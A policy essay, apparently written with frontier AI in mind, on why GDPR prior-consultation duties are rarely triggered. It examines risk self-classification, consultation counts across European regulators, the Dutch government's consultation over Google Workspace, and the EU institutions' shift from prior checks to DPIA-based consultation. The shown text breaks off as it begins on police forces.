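# Why duties to consult a regulator before deployment are rarely triggered, and what this predicts for frontier AI

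## How a duty to consult a regulator in advance works

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a European privacy law, and Britain kept its own version of it after leaving the EU. It requires an organisation to consult the data protection regulator before using personal data in a way that carries a high risk the organisation cannot reduce. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), dealt with only four such consultations in the financial year 2022/23, according to its reply to an information request (ICO, 2023). The Dutch regulator received three in 2023, which *Gegevensbescherming* (Barkhuysen, Bastiaans and colleagues, 2025) describes as rather few.

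Lawmakers have written duties to consult a regulator in advance for building projects, threatened species, food ingredients, new chemicals and, more recently, AI models. They want the regulator to hear of a plan while it can still be changed, because afterwards the regulator can mostly only punish. The duties differ in what an organisation must do before it starts.

Prior consultation is a legal duty to ask a regulator's view before starting an activity. The standard example is the duty in the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). Notification is a duty to tell a regulator about an activity, without having to wait for its view. Someone who opens a café in England has to register it with the local council in advance, but the council cannot refuse. Authorisation forbids an activity until a regulator has approved it. For example, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until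 the medicines regulator has licensed it. One law can contain more than one of these. Article 36 of the GDPR makes prior consultation the general rule, but its fifth paragraph lets member states require authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including public health.

Every such duty also has a trigger, the condition that brings it into force. For the café, the trigger is a fact that a passer-by can check. For consultation under the GDPR, it is a judgement about risk, which causes most of the difficulty.

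### A hospital buys a diagnostic system

A hospital might want to buy a system that reads chest scans and ranks patients by how likely they are to have lung cancer. The supplier would process the scans on its own servers. Someone at the hospital would have to notice that data protection law may require more than a signed contract.

This first decision, on whether a project needs a full assessment, is called screening. The full assessment here is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing of personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, the national regulators' joint advisory body, published nine screening criteria in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), including scoring people, handling sensitive data, working on a large scale, using data about vulnerable people and applying new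 technology. A project that meets two of the nine will usually need a DPIA. The hospital's system meets all five of those named here, and the Working Party's first example of processing likely to need a DPIA is a hospital processing its patients' health data. The Working Party also lists a single doctor's patient records as a case that needs no DPIA.

The hospital may still fail to screen the system if the radiology department buys it as an upgrade to its scanner software, or somebody may screen it and tick the wrong box. In *Besluit boete ICS* (2023), the Dutch regulator fined a credit card company 150,000 euros for carrying out no DPIA after its screening form had wrongly ruled out large-scale processing. The Article 29 Working Party says that an organisation that meets the criteria and still thinks its project harmless should write down its reasons, but the organisation has no duty to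 send them to anyone. Nobody outside the organisation therefore learns of a screening mistake unless a complaint or an inspection reveals it.

It is hard to find out how common such gaps are, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has tried. The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions under a parallel regulation with a similar consultation duty. Of the 72 institutions it questioned, 12 said they routinely screened every new processing activity, and 31 said they had never carried out a DPIA or had none that fell within the survey's request (García Sánchez, 2024, *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024*).

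If the hospital gets past screening, it has to assess the risk by listing what could happen to patients and estimating how likely and how bad each event would be. Some of these events are failures, such as a theft of scans from the supplier's servers. Others can happen while the system works as designed. For instance, it may rank patients from one ethnic group too low because few of them were in the training data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, asks organisations to cover both kinds of event. It does so in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), a guide it adopted in March 2026 for public consultation.

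If the hospital assigns the assessment to its IT security staff, they will probably identify the risk of theft but miss the risk from the ranking. This happens often. Of the 79 DPIAs the EDPS collected from the EU bodies, 37 fell short on assessing risks to people's rights and freedoms. García Sánchez partly blames overreliance on information security methods. A risk that is never listed can't be rated high at the end of the assessment, so the case doesn't reach the regulator, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

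The hospital then adds safeguards. It encrypts the scans, forbids the supplier to reuse them, tests the system on its own past patients and has a radiologist read every scan as well. Some of these safeguards are in place at the time of the assessment and others are only promised, so the EDPB wants organisations to mark each one as planned, partly implemented or implemented. One of the DPIAs from the EU bodies mentioned "possible measures" but named none.

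### Judging what risk is left

Inherent risk is the risk of an activity before any safeguards are counted, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned safeguards. Screening is based on inherent risk, because the Working Party's criteria apply regardless of the safeguards an organisation plans. The duty to consult depends on residual risk.

Suppose the hospital's team scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 4, multiplies the two, and treats any product of 8 or more as high risk. It scores a missed cancer at 4 for severity and 3 for likelihood, so the inherent risk is 12. If the team believes that a second reading by a radiologist will cut the likelihood to 1, the residual risk is 4 and the hospital may go ahead without telling anyone. But busy radiologists may come to rely on the machine's ranking. If the team allows for this and puts the likelihood at 2, the residual risk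 is 8 and the hospital has to consult. The system, patients and safeguards are the same in both cases, so the duty to consult depends on a one-point difference in the team's estimate of how a habit nobody has yet observed will affect the risk.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is also only a convention. The EDPB notes that a risk may be unacceptable because its consequences would be extremely serious, however rarely it occurs. On that view, the hospital's score of 4 would not be enough to show that the risk is acceptable.

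The hospital makes this judgement about itself. This is self-classification, in which the regulated organisation decides whether its own case meets the trigger. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of personal data stored on laptops. If the organisation considers that encryption, access control and backups have reduced the risk enough, it can proceed without consulting the regulator. The main internal check is the data protection officer, an in-house adviser whom many organisations must appoint. In the EDPS's sample, only 26 of the 79 DPIAs documented the officer's involvement in advising on whether to consult. Many of the DPIAs also gave a number for a risk without making clear how it had been reached.

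The law is less clear about the trigger than regulators' guidance suggests. Article 36 requires consultation where a DPIA points to a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", the controller being the organisation in charge of the data. On its own, that phrase seems to mean inherent risk. Under that reading, almost every DPIA would have to go to the regulator, since the law requires a DPIA only where a high risk is already likely. The Working Party read the article together with the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, and concluded that the trigger is residual risk. The British ICO's guidance also uses residual risk, as does the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation*, which adds that consultation is also mandatory for any type of processing listed in Irish regulations.

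The EDPB's 2026 guide defines inherent risk unusually, as the risk given the initial set of planned measures. It defines residual risk as what remains once the organisation has added more measures. A hospital that planned the radiologist's second reading from the start would therefore include its effect in the inherent risk, and would start at 4 instead of 12 on the invented scale. In the usual sense, that 4 is already a residual risk.

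### Approaching the regulator, and waiting

Suppose the hospital's score is 8. Under the EDPB's guide, it can abandon the project, consult the regulator, proceed as planned, or proceed on conditions, such as a change of design. A hospital that abandons the purchase or redesigns the system until the score falls to 6 does not appear in the regulator's figures.

Consulting is unattractive because the hospital must state in writing that it has found a serious risk to its patients and cannot control it, and give that statement to a body that can forbid the project. In *The requests for prior consultation*, Osiej and Czarnecki (2020) report that, in their practice in Poland, managers often avoid consulting because they fear the regulator's reaction, including fines. Failure to consult can itself bring a fine of up to 10 million euros or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but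 only if someone discovers it.

A request can also fail because its paperwork is incomplete or incorrect. The hospital has to send the DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards and a statement of who is responsible for what. In Greece the HDPA, the national data protection authority, also expects a detailed description of the residual high risks and their possible consequences. The first request in Poland, in October 2018, got no advice because it lacked required elements and came with an incorrect power of attorney. In Britain the ICO decides within ten days whether to accept a DPIA for prior consultation, and it may still want to discuss the project if it declines. Some of the EU bodies in the EDPS survey had chosen from the outset to ask a regulator informally instead of using the legal procedure.

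Once the regulator has the papers, the hospital enters a standstill, a period after notifying or consulting in which the activity may not begin. Under Article 36, the regulator has up to eight weeks to give its advice. It can extend this by six weeks in complex cases, and the clock can stop while it waits for information it has requested. The standstill follows from the requirement to consult "prior to processing"; the article does not separately forbid the hospital to switch the system on during those weeks. The ICO explicitly tells organisations in its guidance that they cannot go ahead until they have consulted. A wait of fourteen weeks or more is a burden for a hospital with a signed contract and a delivery date, and only organisations that come forward face it.

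The ICO may reply that the hospital has dealt with the risks and can proceed, or it may advise further safeguards. It can also issue a formal warning that the plan would probably break the law, and if its concerns are more serious, it can limit or ban the processing. Article 36 itself requires the regulator to write only if it thinks the plan would infringe the regulation, so the hospital may hear nothing. This is the biggest practical difference between prior consultation and authorisation, because a drug company that hears nothing still has no licence.

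### The missing denominator

Uptake is the number of cases in which an organisation consulted the regulator as required, divided by the number in which it should have. The British and Dutch figures give, at best, only the first number. Nobody has counted the British projects that had a high residual risk that year, so four consultations could mean an uptake of 80 per cent if there were five such projects, or 1 per cent if there were four hundred.

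It is not obvious how anyone could count *N*. It consists of projects whose residual risk was actually high, whatever their owners concluded, but only the owners' conclusions are on record. A diagnostic system that skipped a required consultation looks the same as one that never needed it. Drug regulators have less of this problem because a pharmacist can look up whether a medicine has a licence.

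The number of DPIAs is a poor substitute for the number of projects that required consultation. According to García Sánchez, the EU bodies had carried out 242 DPIAs since 2018. Many of those will have properly ended with a low residual risk, so no consultation was required. The count also leaves out projects for which a body should have done a DPIA but did not. The EDPS took a better approach by asking each body for its two most recent DPIAs in which it had decided against consulting (ten each from the Commission, the Parliament and the Council's General Secretariat). A regulator can review these files to check whether the decision was right, but they don't include projects that were wrongly screened out before a DPIA.

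The numerator is also uncertain. In a later reply, the ICO (2023) said it had received six DPIAs under Article 36 in 2022/23, whereas in July it had reported four consultations. The difference may be due to the acceptance check, since the ICO can receive a DPIA that does not qualify. Because the numbers are so small, a change in what the ICO counts can raise the total by half.

A low number of consultations can therefore be read in two ways. On the first reading, the duty changes what organisations do before they ever consult the regulator. They know that a high residual risk means delay and scrutiny, so they add safeguards until the risk is no longer high or abandon the project, and only the hard cases reach the regulator. The EDPS had written in its guidance that "we do not expect that there will be many prior consultations". Several EU bodies said they had never consulted because their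 measures had always reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

On the other reading, risky cases exist but do not reach the regulator, because organisations miss them at screening, fail to list the worst risks, overrate their own safeguards or prefer not to draw attention to themselves. The EDPS leaned towards this reading in 2024. It said that it had expected at least some consultations, and definitely more than it had received, and it gave the small number as one of its reasons for running the survey.

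A regulator may receive few consultations both because some organisations reduce the risk and because others only record safeguards without applying them. For example, one hospital might make its radiologists read every scan before they see the machine's ranking, which reduces the risk. Another might write the same safeguard into its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) but never enforce it. Neither hospital would consult the regulator, so neither would appear in its count of consultations.

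## Article 36 of the GDPR: how often organisations have consulted

Some European regulators have published much higher figures than the British and Dutch ones. Finland's regulator opened 71 consultations in 2022, though Finland has about a twelfth of Britain's population. The difference may arise because organisations in some countries consult more or because regulators count different things, and there is some evidence for both.

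### The procedure and its trigger

The regulator has eight weeks to answer a consultation and can take six more. The British version of the law, *Article 36 Prior consultation*, requires the ICO to announce and explain any extension within a month of receiving the request. The wait can last longer than the combined fourteen weeks, or 98 days. The Swedish regulator took 102 days on average in 2024, compared with 73 in 2023 and 77 in 2025, according to its annual report, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten's *Årsredovisning 2025*. It also reports that it met the legal deadline in every case, presumably because the time it spent waiting for missing information did not count, as Article 36 allows.

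The article's wording suggests inherent risk, but regulators read it as residual risk, which affects what the published numbers measure. In June 2023 someone asked the ICO, in the article's own words, how many DPIAs it had received that showed a high risk in the absence of measures. The ICO answered about residual risk instead, saying it had dealt with four consultations about high risks that the organisations were unable to mitigate.

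Paragraph 2 of the article gives some support to the literal reading. Under it, the regulator must advise when it thinks a plan would break the law, "in particular where the controller has insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". If only organisations that had failed to reduce a risk consulted, nearly every request would meet that description, and there would be little need to single it out. The phrase makes more sense if organisations also submit plans whose safeguards they consider sufficient, so that the regulator can check them.

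The recitals support the regulators' reading. They call for consultation where an organisation cannot reduce a high risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. The Polish regulator used almost the same words in its reply to Osiej and Czarnecki, and the Swedish regulator uses them in its annual report. Cost therefore affects whether an organisation must consult, so a hospital that could make its scan-reading system safe only by doubling its radiology staff might still have to do so.

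### What regulators have counted

The broadest comparison is a survey that Osiej and Czarnecki published in October 2020 on GDPR.pl, a Polish data protection portal. They asked national regulators how many requests for prior consultation each had received, and relied entirely on the replies. The table adds requests per million people, based on approximate populations, and the survey's count of fines for each country.

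| Country | Requests by October 2020 | Requests per million people | Fines by October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 16 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | 9 | not given |
| Sweden | 30 | 3 | not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 0.01 | 26 |
| Poland | no advice given | – | 9 |

Osiej and Czarnecki put Finland and Sweden's combined share of requests at around 65 per cent, which implies a total of about 185. The countries in the table account for 176 of these, so any other regulators that replied can have received very few.

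The ranking changes when requests are counted per person. Iceland's five requests came from fewer than 400,000 people, which puts its rate close to Finland's. Britain had one request for every 6.7 million people. Germany has a separate regulator in each federal state, and the survey found a single request in the whole country.

The GDPR had applied for a little over two years by then, so Sweden had received about 13 requests a year (30 in total) and Britain about four (10 in total). Later numbers were similar. Sweden received 16 consultations in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and Britain had four in 2022/23. If the early numbers were low only because organisations were slow to learn about a new duty, the later ones should have been higher.

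In its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), the Dutch regulator reports five consultations for 2024, up from three in 2023. The Finnish figures come from *Verksamhetsberättelse 2024* (2025), the annual report of the data protection ombudsman's office (Dataombudsmannens byrå). The next table compares the consultations with the data breaches that organisations reported to the same regulators.

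| Country and year | Consultations | Breach notifications | Breach notifications per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2023 | 3 | 25,694 | 8,565 |
| Netherlands 2024 | 5 | 37,839 | 7,568 |
| Sweden 2023 | 16 | 5,961 | 373 |
| Sweden 2024 | 12 | 6,514 | 543 |
| Sweden 2025 | 13 | 12,276 | 944 |
| Finland 2022 | 71 | 5,446 | 77 |
| Finland 2023 | 23 | 6,894 | 300 |
| Finland 2024 | 11 | 7,152 | 650 |

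Finnish breach notifications stayed high in 2025, making up almost half of the 15,400 cases that reached the regulator, according to MLex's *Nearly half of Finnish data complaints involved personal data breaches, report says* (2026).

Data breaches are a useful comparison because the same organisations report them to the same regulators under the same law. An organisation that loses personal data, or lets the wrong people see it, has 72 hours to notify the regulator if the breach is likely to put people at risk. The organisation judges that risk itself, as it does before a consultation. So self-classification alone can't explain why organisations consult regulators about so few planned projects.

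The two duties differ in other ways, though. An organisation must report a breach that poses a risk, but it must consult only when the risk is high. A breach has also already happened, and other people may know about it. Some of the attackers behind Sweden's large breaches in 2025 published the data they stole. An organisation that does not report a breach like that is likely to be found out, whereas nobody outside a hospital knows how it scored the risk of a system it has not yet switched on.

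The breach figures are also inflated, because one incident at a supplier can require every affected customer to notify the regulator. In the Netherlands in 2024, 5,313 organisations reported the same cyberattack. The Dutch regulator had also made it easier to report breaches in bulk, and bulk reports rose from 5,480 to 14,067. Without these two groups, the regulator would still have received more than 18,000 notifications, compared with five consultations.

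Article 36(4) contains a separate duty, used much more often, for governments to consult the regulator while they prepare legislation on the processing of personal data. The Dutch regulator counted 87 reviews of draft legislation in 2023 and 83 in 2024, on subjects that ranged from cameras in slaughterhouses to the registration of taxi rides. This duty applies whether or not a ministry has found a high risk. The ministry only has to notice that its bill involves personal data, which anyone can check by reading the bill.

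### What the high counts contain

Finland's 90 requests may be weaker evidence that the duty can work than they appear, because later figures raise doubts about what the Finnish regulator was counting. In 2022 it opened 71 consultations and closed 249, so at least 178 of the closed cases were opened before that year. At 71 requests a year, a regulator that answered within the fourteen-week deadline would have only about 19 open at any time. Either most of the Finnish cases had run far past the deadline, perhaps because it had been suspended, or many of them were documents that needed no formal advice.

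Finnish research law offers a possible source for such documents. According to *Scientific research FAQ*, researchers must send a DPIA to the ombudsman's office when they seek prior consultation, and also when their research uses sensitive data, such as health records, and limits people's usual rights over their data. In the second case, they must send it even if they have reduced every risk. Finland's *Data Protection Act* (2018) also lists a DPIA among the safeguards for using sensitive data in research, which probably increases the number of assessments researchers write.

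The office may have filed the research assessments under prior consultation, which would explain both the high count and the large number of old cases, but the published figures don't show whether it did. New consultations fell from 71 in 2022 to 23 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. In October 2023 the office introduced a new case management system, which it says improved its statistics. A change in how it classified cases might account for part of the fall, although the system was in use for only the last three months of 2023. Finland's total for 2024 no longer stands out from Sweden's, though it is still about twice as high per head.

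The Swedish count also includes consultations made under different duties. Nearly half of the 13 consultations in 2025 concerned law enforcement, where the police and similar bodies have to consult in more situations than other organisations. That leaves about seven from all other organisations in a country of more than 10 million people. The Finnish statistics combine work under the GDPR and the separate EU directive on law enforcement, so Finland's consultations may also include some from the police.

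National authorisation rules under Article 36(5) could raise the consultation counts. They do not seem to have done so in the Netherlands or Sweden, where the regulators list permits separately from consultations. The Dutch regulator recorded 833 permits and model protocols in 2024, most likely because organisations need its permission to share criminal records with one another. Sweden received 346 applications for camera surveillance permits in 2024. It abolished the permit requirement in April 2025, and organisations now judge for themselves whether they may install a camera. The British version of Article 36 no longer contains paragraph 5.

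Poland's figure differs for the simpler reason that it counts advice given, whereas the figures for Finland and Sweden count requests. The Polish regulator said it had never given advice, so the comparison leaves out the request it turned away in 2018. Croatia's 35 requests remain unexplained. Osiej and Czarnecki only put an exclamation mark after the number.

### Testing the explanations

The Polish regulator considers the low numbers natural. It told Osiej and Czarnecki that consultation is for an "exceptional situation" in which an organisation cannot find any adequate way to protect people. This fairly describes the residual-risk trigger and explains why no country has thousands of consultations, but it doesn't explain why the numbers differ between countries that share the same trigger. The Netherlands has more than three times as many people as Finland but had less than half as many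 consultations in 2024.

Consultations would also be rare if organisations failed to recognise their own high risks. In November 2024 the Dutch regulator published its investigation of DUO, the agency that pays student grants. As Barkhuysen and colleagues describe it, DUO used an algorithm to choose which students to check for fraud. The algorithm gave higher scores to younger students, students in vocational education and students who lived at certain distances from their parents. Students with a non-European migration background scored higher and faced more checks, which the regulator found to be discrimination. An agency that overlooked this discrimination in its DPIA would see no high risk to consult about. The regulator acknowledges in its annual report that it still has only a limited view of which organisations use discriminatory algorithms.

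### Fear of the regulator

Osiej and Czarnecki compared the number of fines in each country with the number of consultations to see whether fear of fines deters organisations from consulting. Germany, with 26 fines and one request, fits their theory, as does Poland. But Iceland had about ninety times as many requests per head as Britain, although Iceland had two fines and Britain three. The causation could also run the other way, since organisations that consult may commit fewer offences. Osiej and Czarnecki say they have too little data to establish a cause.

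Later figures give the theory little support. Swedish fines under the GDPR fell from 11 in 2023 to six in 2024 and three in 2025, but consultations did not rise. Finnish law bars the regulator from fining public authorities. This may have made them more willing to consult, but the exemption also applied while consultations fell from 71 to 11.

Managers may still be afraid, whatever the statistics show. In a Dutch parliamentary debate in May 2021, the liberal MP Ellian said that uncertainty about the law and fear of fines were paralysing smaller businesses (Tweede Kamer, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2021). Osiej and Czarnecki think such fear is misguided because an organisation that consults gets a binding opinion and need not worry about later objections from the regulator, but this overstates the protection. Article 36 requires the regulator to give written advice only when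 it thinks the plan would break the law, and under the recitals a regulator that does not respond in time can still intervene afterwards, even with a ban.

However, consulting rarely seems to lead to punishment. The Swedish regulator handled 41 consultations from 2023 to 2025. For the same period, it lists no formal warnings under the GDPR and only one ban on processing.

An organisation that doesn't consult also faces little risk of a penalty. Of the 326 inspections that the Swedish regulator opened in 2025, 312 began with a complaint, and people can complain only about something they have noticed. The regulator issued three fines that year, two to companies over their handling of an employee's alcohol tests and one to a public body over an insecure web form. The Dutch regulator reports ten national investigations in 2024. With so few inspections, even a manager who knows about the maximum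 fine may reasonably expect never to pay it.

### Paperwork and informal advice

Formal requirements have blocked some requests. In Poland, a request must satisfy the general code of administrative procedure as well as Article 36, and the regulator declines to advise if anything is missing. But this can explain only a small part of why requests are so rare, because the Polish regulator had received very few letters titled "request for prior consultation", even counting those it did not accept. In Sweden, the regulator completed as many consultations each year as it received, so formal requirements do not seem to have blocked requests there.

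Most of the Polish letters were questions about how the law applied to a particular case. The regulator concluded that organisations often confuse prior consultation with a request for its opinion. If a regulator accepted such letters, the count for its country would be too high, and this may have happened in some of the countries in the survey.

Many organisations seem willing to approach a regulator if they can do it informally, without having to declare that they have found a high risk they cannot control. Dutch data protection officers sent their regulator 670 questions in 2023 and 613 in 2024. The Swedish regulator received 3,716 written enquiries in 2025, and about half of all its enquiries came from organisations.

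Organisations discuss some plainly risky projects with regulators informally. The Swedish regulator runs a "regulatory sandbox", in which it advises on new projects through a series of conversations and publishes a report. Four large banks used it to explore sharing customer data to fight fraud and money laundering. The municipality of Kalmar joined in 2025 with an AI service for its social services department. In the Netherlands, the tax authority asked the regulator whether it needed new legislation to process tax returns automatically. These projects might never have met the trigger for prior consultation, but they show that regulators can learn about sensitive plans in other ways, so a low count under Article 36 understates how much regulators know.

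### Weak assessments

Osiej and Czarnecki also suggest that organisations fail to carry out reliable DPIAs and so never identify the projects that need consultation. This explanation has the best direct evidence of any, since nearly half of the EU institutions' DPIAs that García Sánchez reviewed were weak on this point. Those institutions are public bodies with their own regulator, though, so companies may do better or worse.

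There are signs of the same weakness in the Netherlands. For 2024, the regulator reports a worrying increase in signals that data protection officers were badly placed to do their work, especially in government. Some held conflicting roles or had too little time, and others came under pressure because of their advice. In the parliamentary debate of 2021, the MP Azarkan spoke of organisations with one or two officers for 30,000 or 40,000 employees. An officer in that position can hardly check whether every project's residual risk is as low as its managers claim.

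If poor assessments are the main reason for so few consultations, better ones should lead to more. The Swedish regulator published a practical guide to DPIAs, with templates, in February 2025 and received 13 consultations that year, one more than in 2024. One year is too short to test this properly. Better assessments might also lead organisations to add safeguards earlier, in which case the number of consultations could stay the same or fall.

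### The Dutch government consults about Google

Consultations usually remain confidential. In 2023 the ICO refused to release even the titles of the four DPIAs it had dealt with, because British law makes it a crime for its staff to disclose such information without authority. One Dutch consultation, which concerned Google, became public because the Minister of Justice and Security wrote to parliament about it on 1 March 2021.

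The ministry had assessed Google's office software, then called G Suite and now Workspace, for government use and negotiated with Google about the risks it found. Some high risks remained, largely because Google kept too much freedom to decide how it used data about what people did in the software. The ministry could train its staff and change its settings, but it could not change what Google did on its own servers. Because it could not reduce the remaining high risks itself, it asked the regulator for advice.

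If the regulator received the request on the day of the minister's letter, eight weeks ended on 26 April and fourteen weeks on 7 June. The letter was one of 23 items on the agenda when a parliamentary committee met on 20 May. The regulator advised against using the software while the high risks remained. That summer Google agreed to changes that addressed those risks.

The consultation gave a large customer more leverage over its supplier, but most customers start with much less. In the May debate, the Labour MP Kathmann said companies often break privacy law because they are no match for a supplier like Microsoft. The government could negotiate better terms, at great expense, but even semi-public bodies such as hospitals were sometimes unable to use the resulting software. Kathmann asked whether the EU could keep software off the market until it complied with the law, which would move the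 duty from the customer to the supplier.

Article 36 places the duty to consult on each customer, as the organisation that decides to use the software. Any Dutch organisation that used the same Google product on the same terms would presumably have faced similar risks, and should have consulted the regulator if it could not reduce them. One popular product could therefore lead to hundreds of requests, just as one cyberattack led to 5,313 breach notifications in 2024. Yet the Dutch regulator received only three requests in 2023 and five in 2024, across all products. Some customers may have relied on the government's negotiations, and others probably accepted the supplier's assurances or never assessed the product.

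### Proposed changes to the law

In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would amend Article 35, on DPIAs, but not Article 36. The EDPB would prepare EU-wide lists of the kinds of processing that do and do not need a DPIA, replacing the national lists, as well as a common template and method. The Swedish regulator, Integritetsskyddsmyndigheten, had asked in January 2025 for a review of the regulation, with more emphasis on risk, and now considers the need for changes obvious.

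Common lists could reduce mistakes at screening, because a project manager would check a list instead of weighing general criteria. A common method might make it harder to lower a risk score without giving a reason. Even with both, the regulator would not receive a copy of the assessment, and the organisation would still decide for itself whether a high risk remained.

The package would also limit breach notification to breaches likely to cause a high risk, and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours. The number of breach notifications would probably fall, which would narrow the gap between notifications and consultations even if no more organisations consulted.

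## EU institutions and police forces: when the trigger is the kind of processing

National regulators all apply the GDPR's trigger, so their figures can't show what would happen under a different one. Two other sets of European rules allow that comparison. Until 2018, EU institutions had to submit certain kinds of processing to their regulator, the EDPS, whatever safeguards they planned. Since then, their duty has been much like the GDPR's. Police forces and prosecutors have both kinds of duty at once.

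### Prior checking in the EU institutions

Under Article 27 of Regulation 45/2001, the EDPS had to check in advance any processing likely to present "specific risks" to people. The article listed the main kinds, including processing data about health or suspected offences, evaluating people's ability or conduct, and excluding people from a right, benefit or contract. An agency planning a new staff appraisal system could see that the system would evaluate conduct, and it had to notify the EDPS however well it protected the files. A data protection officer who was unsure whether a project needed a check had to ask the EDPS, which decided.

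The EDPS called these submissions notifications, but it answered them with an opinion, so the duty was a form of prior consultation. The yearly figures up to 2017 come from the EDPS's *Annual Report 2017* (2018). The last row gives an upper limit for the years after the change, and the next part of this section derives that limit.

| Year | Submissions to the EDPS | Prior-check opinions |
|---|---|---|
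| 2005 | 65 | 42 |
| 2006 | 63 | 66 |
| 2007 | 176 | 131 |
| 2008 | 128 | 120 |
| 2009 | 110 | 110 |
| 2010 | 89 | 55 |
| 2011 | 164 | 71 |
| 2012 | 119 | 71 |
| 2013 | 272 | 91 |
| 2014 | 80 | 144 |
| 2015 | 65 | 67 |
| 2016 | 65 | 52 |
| 2017 | 124 | 58 |
| Late 2018 to late 2024, all years together | at most 163 | – |

The institutions sent 1,520 notifications in thirteen years, or about 117 a year, compared with Britain's four consultations in 2022/23.

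Much of what the EDPS received was routine. In 2017, 83 per cent of the notifications concerned administration, such as recruitment, annual appraisals and disciplinary inquiries (one chart caption in the annual report reverses the shares). Only about 21 notifications concerned the institutions' main work. Every institution recruits and appraises staff, so a trigger based on the kind of processing brought the EDPS similar procedures from many institutions. In seven cases that year, it issued an opinion that the processing did not need a prior check.

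The volume of notifications seems to have caused delays. In 2013 the EDPS received 272 notifications and issued 91 opinions. The next year it received 80 and issued 144, so it was probably still working through the earlier ones. Over the whole period, notifications exceeded opinions by 442. The backlog was smaller than that, because one opinion could cover several notifications and some notifications did not qualify.

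Some "prior" checks also took place after the systems were in use. The institutions were already running many of the systems that Article 27 covered when the EDPS began work in 2004. The jump in 2013 probably includes late notifications too, since the institutions are unlikely to have started more than twice as many risky operations that year as in 2012.

Compliance was incomplete, but the EDPS could measure it. Most institutions kept an inventory of their processing, so the EDPS could compare the operations that needed a check with those it had been told about. UKAuthority's *EDPS says survey shows institutions are doing well*, a trade press article on one of the EDPS's two-yearly surveys, reports that notification rates had generally risen. Where rates had fallen, the EDPS often attributed the fall to new processing, which made it hard to get close to 100 per cent. An inventory would not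 be enough to measure compliance under the GDPR, because it doesn't show whether an organisation's safeguards work.

### The change in 2018

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1725* (2018) repealed the old rules. Its Article 40 requires an institution to consult the EDPS if a DPIA points to a high risk and the institution believes it cannot reduce that risk by reasonable means. The GDPR mentions reasonable means only in its recitals, while Article 40 makes the institution's own opinion part of the trigger.

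García Sánchez doesn't give the number of consultations since then, but his other figures set an upper limit. None of the 79 DPIAs in the EDPS's sample led to a consultation. If those 79 are among the 242 carried out in about six years, at most 163 DPIAs led to a consultation, or about 27 a year. From 2014 to 2017, the last four years of the annual figures, the EDPS received an average of 84 notifications a year. Submissions therefore fell by at least two-thirds, and probably by much more, since the EDPS would hardly have complained about 27 consultations a year.

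The EDPS's survey covered only administrative data and left out the police and judicial work of bodies such as Europol. This should not distort the comparison much, because the EDPS took over supervising Europol only in 2017, so the earlier figures also include little of that work.

The residual-risk test can explain only part of the fall. The institutions wrote about 40 DPIAs a year, so even if they had sent the EDPS every one, it would have received less than half the earlier rate of 84 a year. The other cases dropped out before anyone judged residual risk, either because the processing no longer counted as risky enough for a DPIA or because the institution failed to do one. The test can explain at most the further drop from 40 a year to the few that the EDPS received.

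At first, institutions often failed to do DPIAs. In 2020 they had finalised only 17, although at the earlier rate they would have sent the EDPS about a hundred notifications since the change. According to Agence Europe's *Few EU bodies have finalised a data protection impact assessment*, most institutions had not completed any, and the finished DPIAs ran from 5 to 55 pages. A DPIA may have been more work than a notification. The EDPS had warned the institutions in 2017, when it held three workshops for data protection officers and three training sessions for managers, and wrote twice to the top management of every institution.

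The institutions seem to have been better at recognising risky processing than at judging what risk remained. García Sánchez found no structural problem in how they recognised risks at screening. But some failed to carry those risks into the DPIA, often because the template had no place for them, and others listed a risk but ignored it in the assessment. Under the old rules, recognising the kind of processing would have been enough to bring the case to the EDPS.

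Part of the fall may have done no harm. If the institutions stopped sending in their recruitment procedures, the EDPS lost little that it needed to see. A fairer comparison is with the 21 notifications in 2017 about the institutions' main work, and the upper limit of 27 consultations a year is high enough to cover all of them. The EDPS's own view that it should have received more consultations is better evidence that hard cases were not sent in.

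Shared projects created another gap. Two institutions told the EDPS that they had not consulted it separately because they relied on another institution's DPIA. In 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises banks jointly with national authorities, asked whether one of these authorities could consult its own regulator on behalf of them all. The EDPS said no, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The ECB must consult the EDPS itself if the conditions for consultation are met.

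The bank's question shows that institutions still ask the EDPS for advice, as they did before 2018. The EDPS numbered its November reply as its eighteenth supervisory opinion of the year. In 2017 it issued 27 formal opinions on general questions, as well as the 58 on prior checks. So requests for general advice do not appear to have replaced the prior checks.

The same institutions also need the EDPS's authorisation for some decisions, and whether they need it is a simple question of fact. In 2025 the Commission obtained three authorisations to transfer personal data to Türkiye, North Macedonia and Serbia for its student exchange and volunteering programmes. An institution also needs the EDPS's consent before it dismisses its data protection officer early. The EDPS reprimanded the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency for failing to get it. The clear trigger did not make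 them comply, but it made the breach easy to establish, and a dismissed officer has good reason to report one.

### How a police force works through the test

The Law Enforcement Directive is the EU law on how police, prosecutors and similar authorities use personal data. Article 28 requires them to consult the regulator before they start processing data for a new filing system if a DPIA shows a high residual risk, or if the type of processing, especially with new technology or procedures, involves a high risk in itself.

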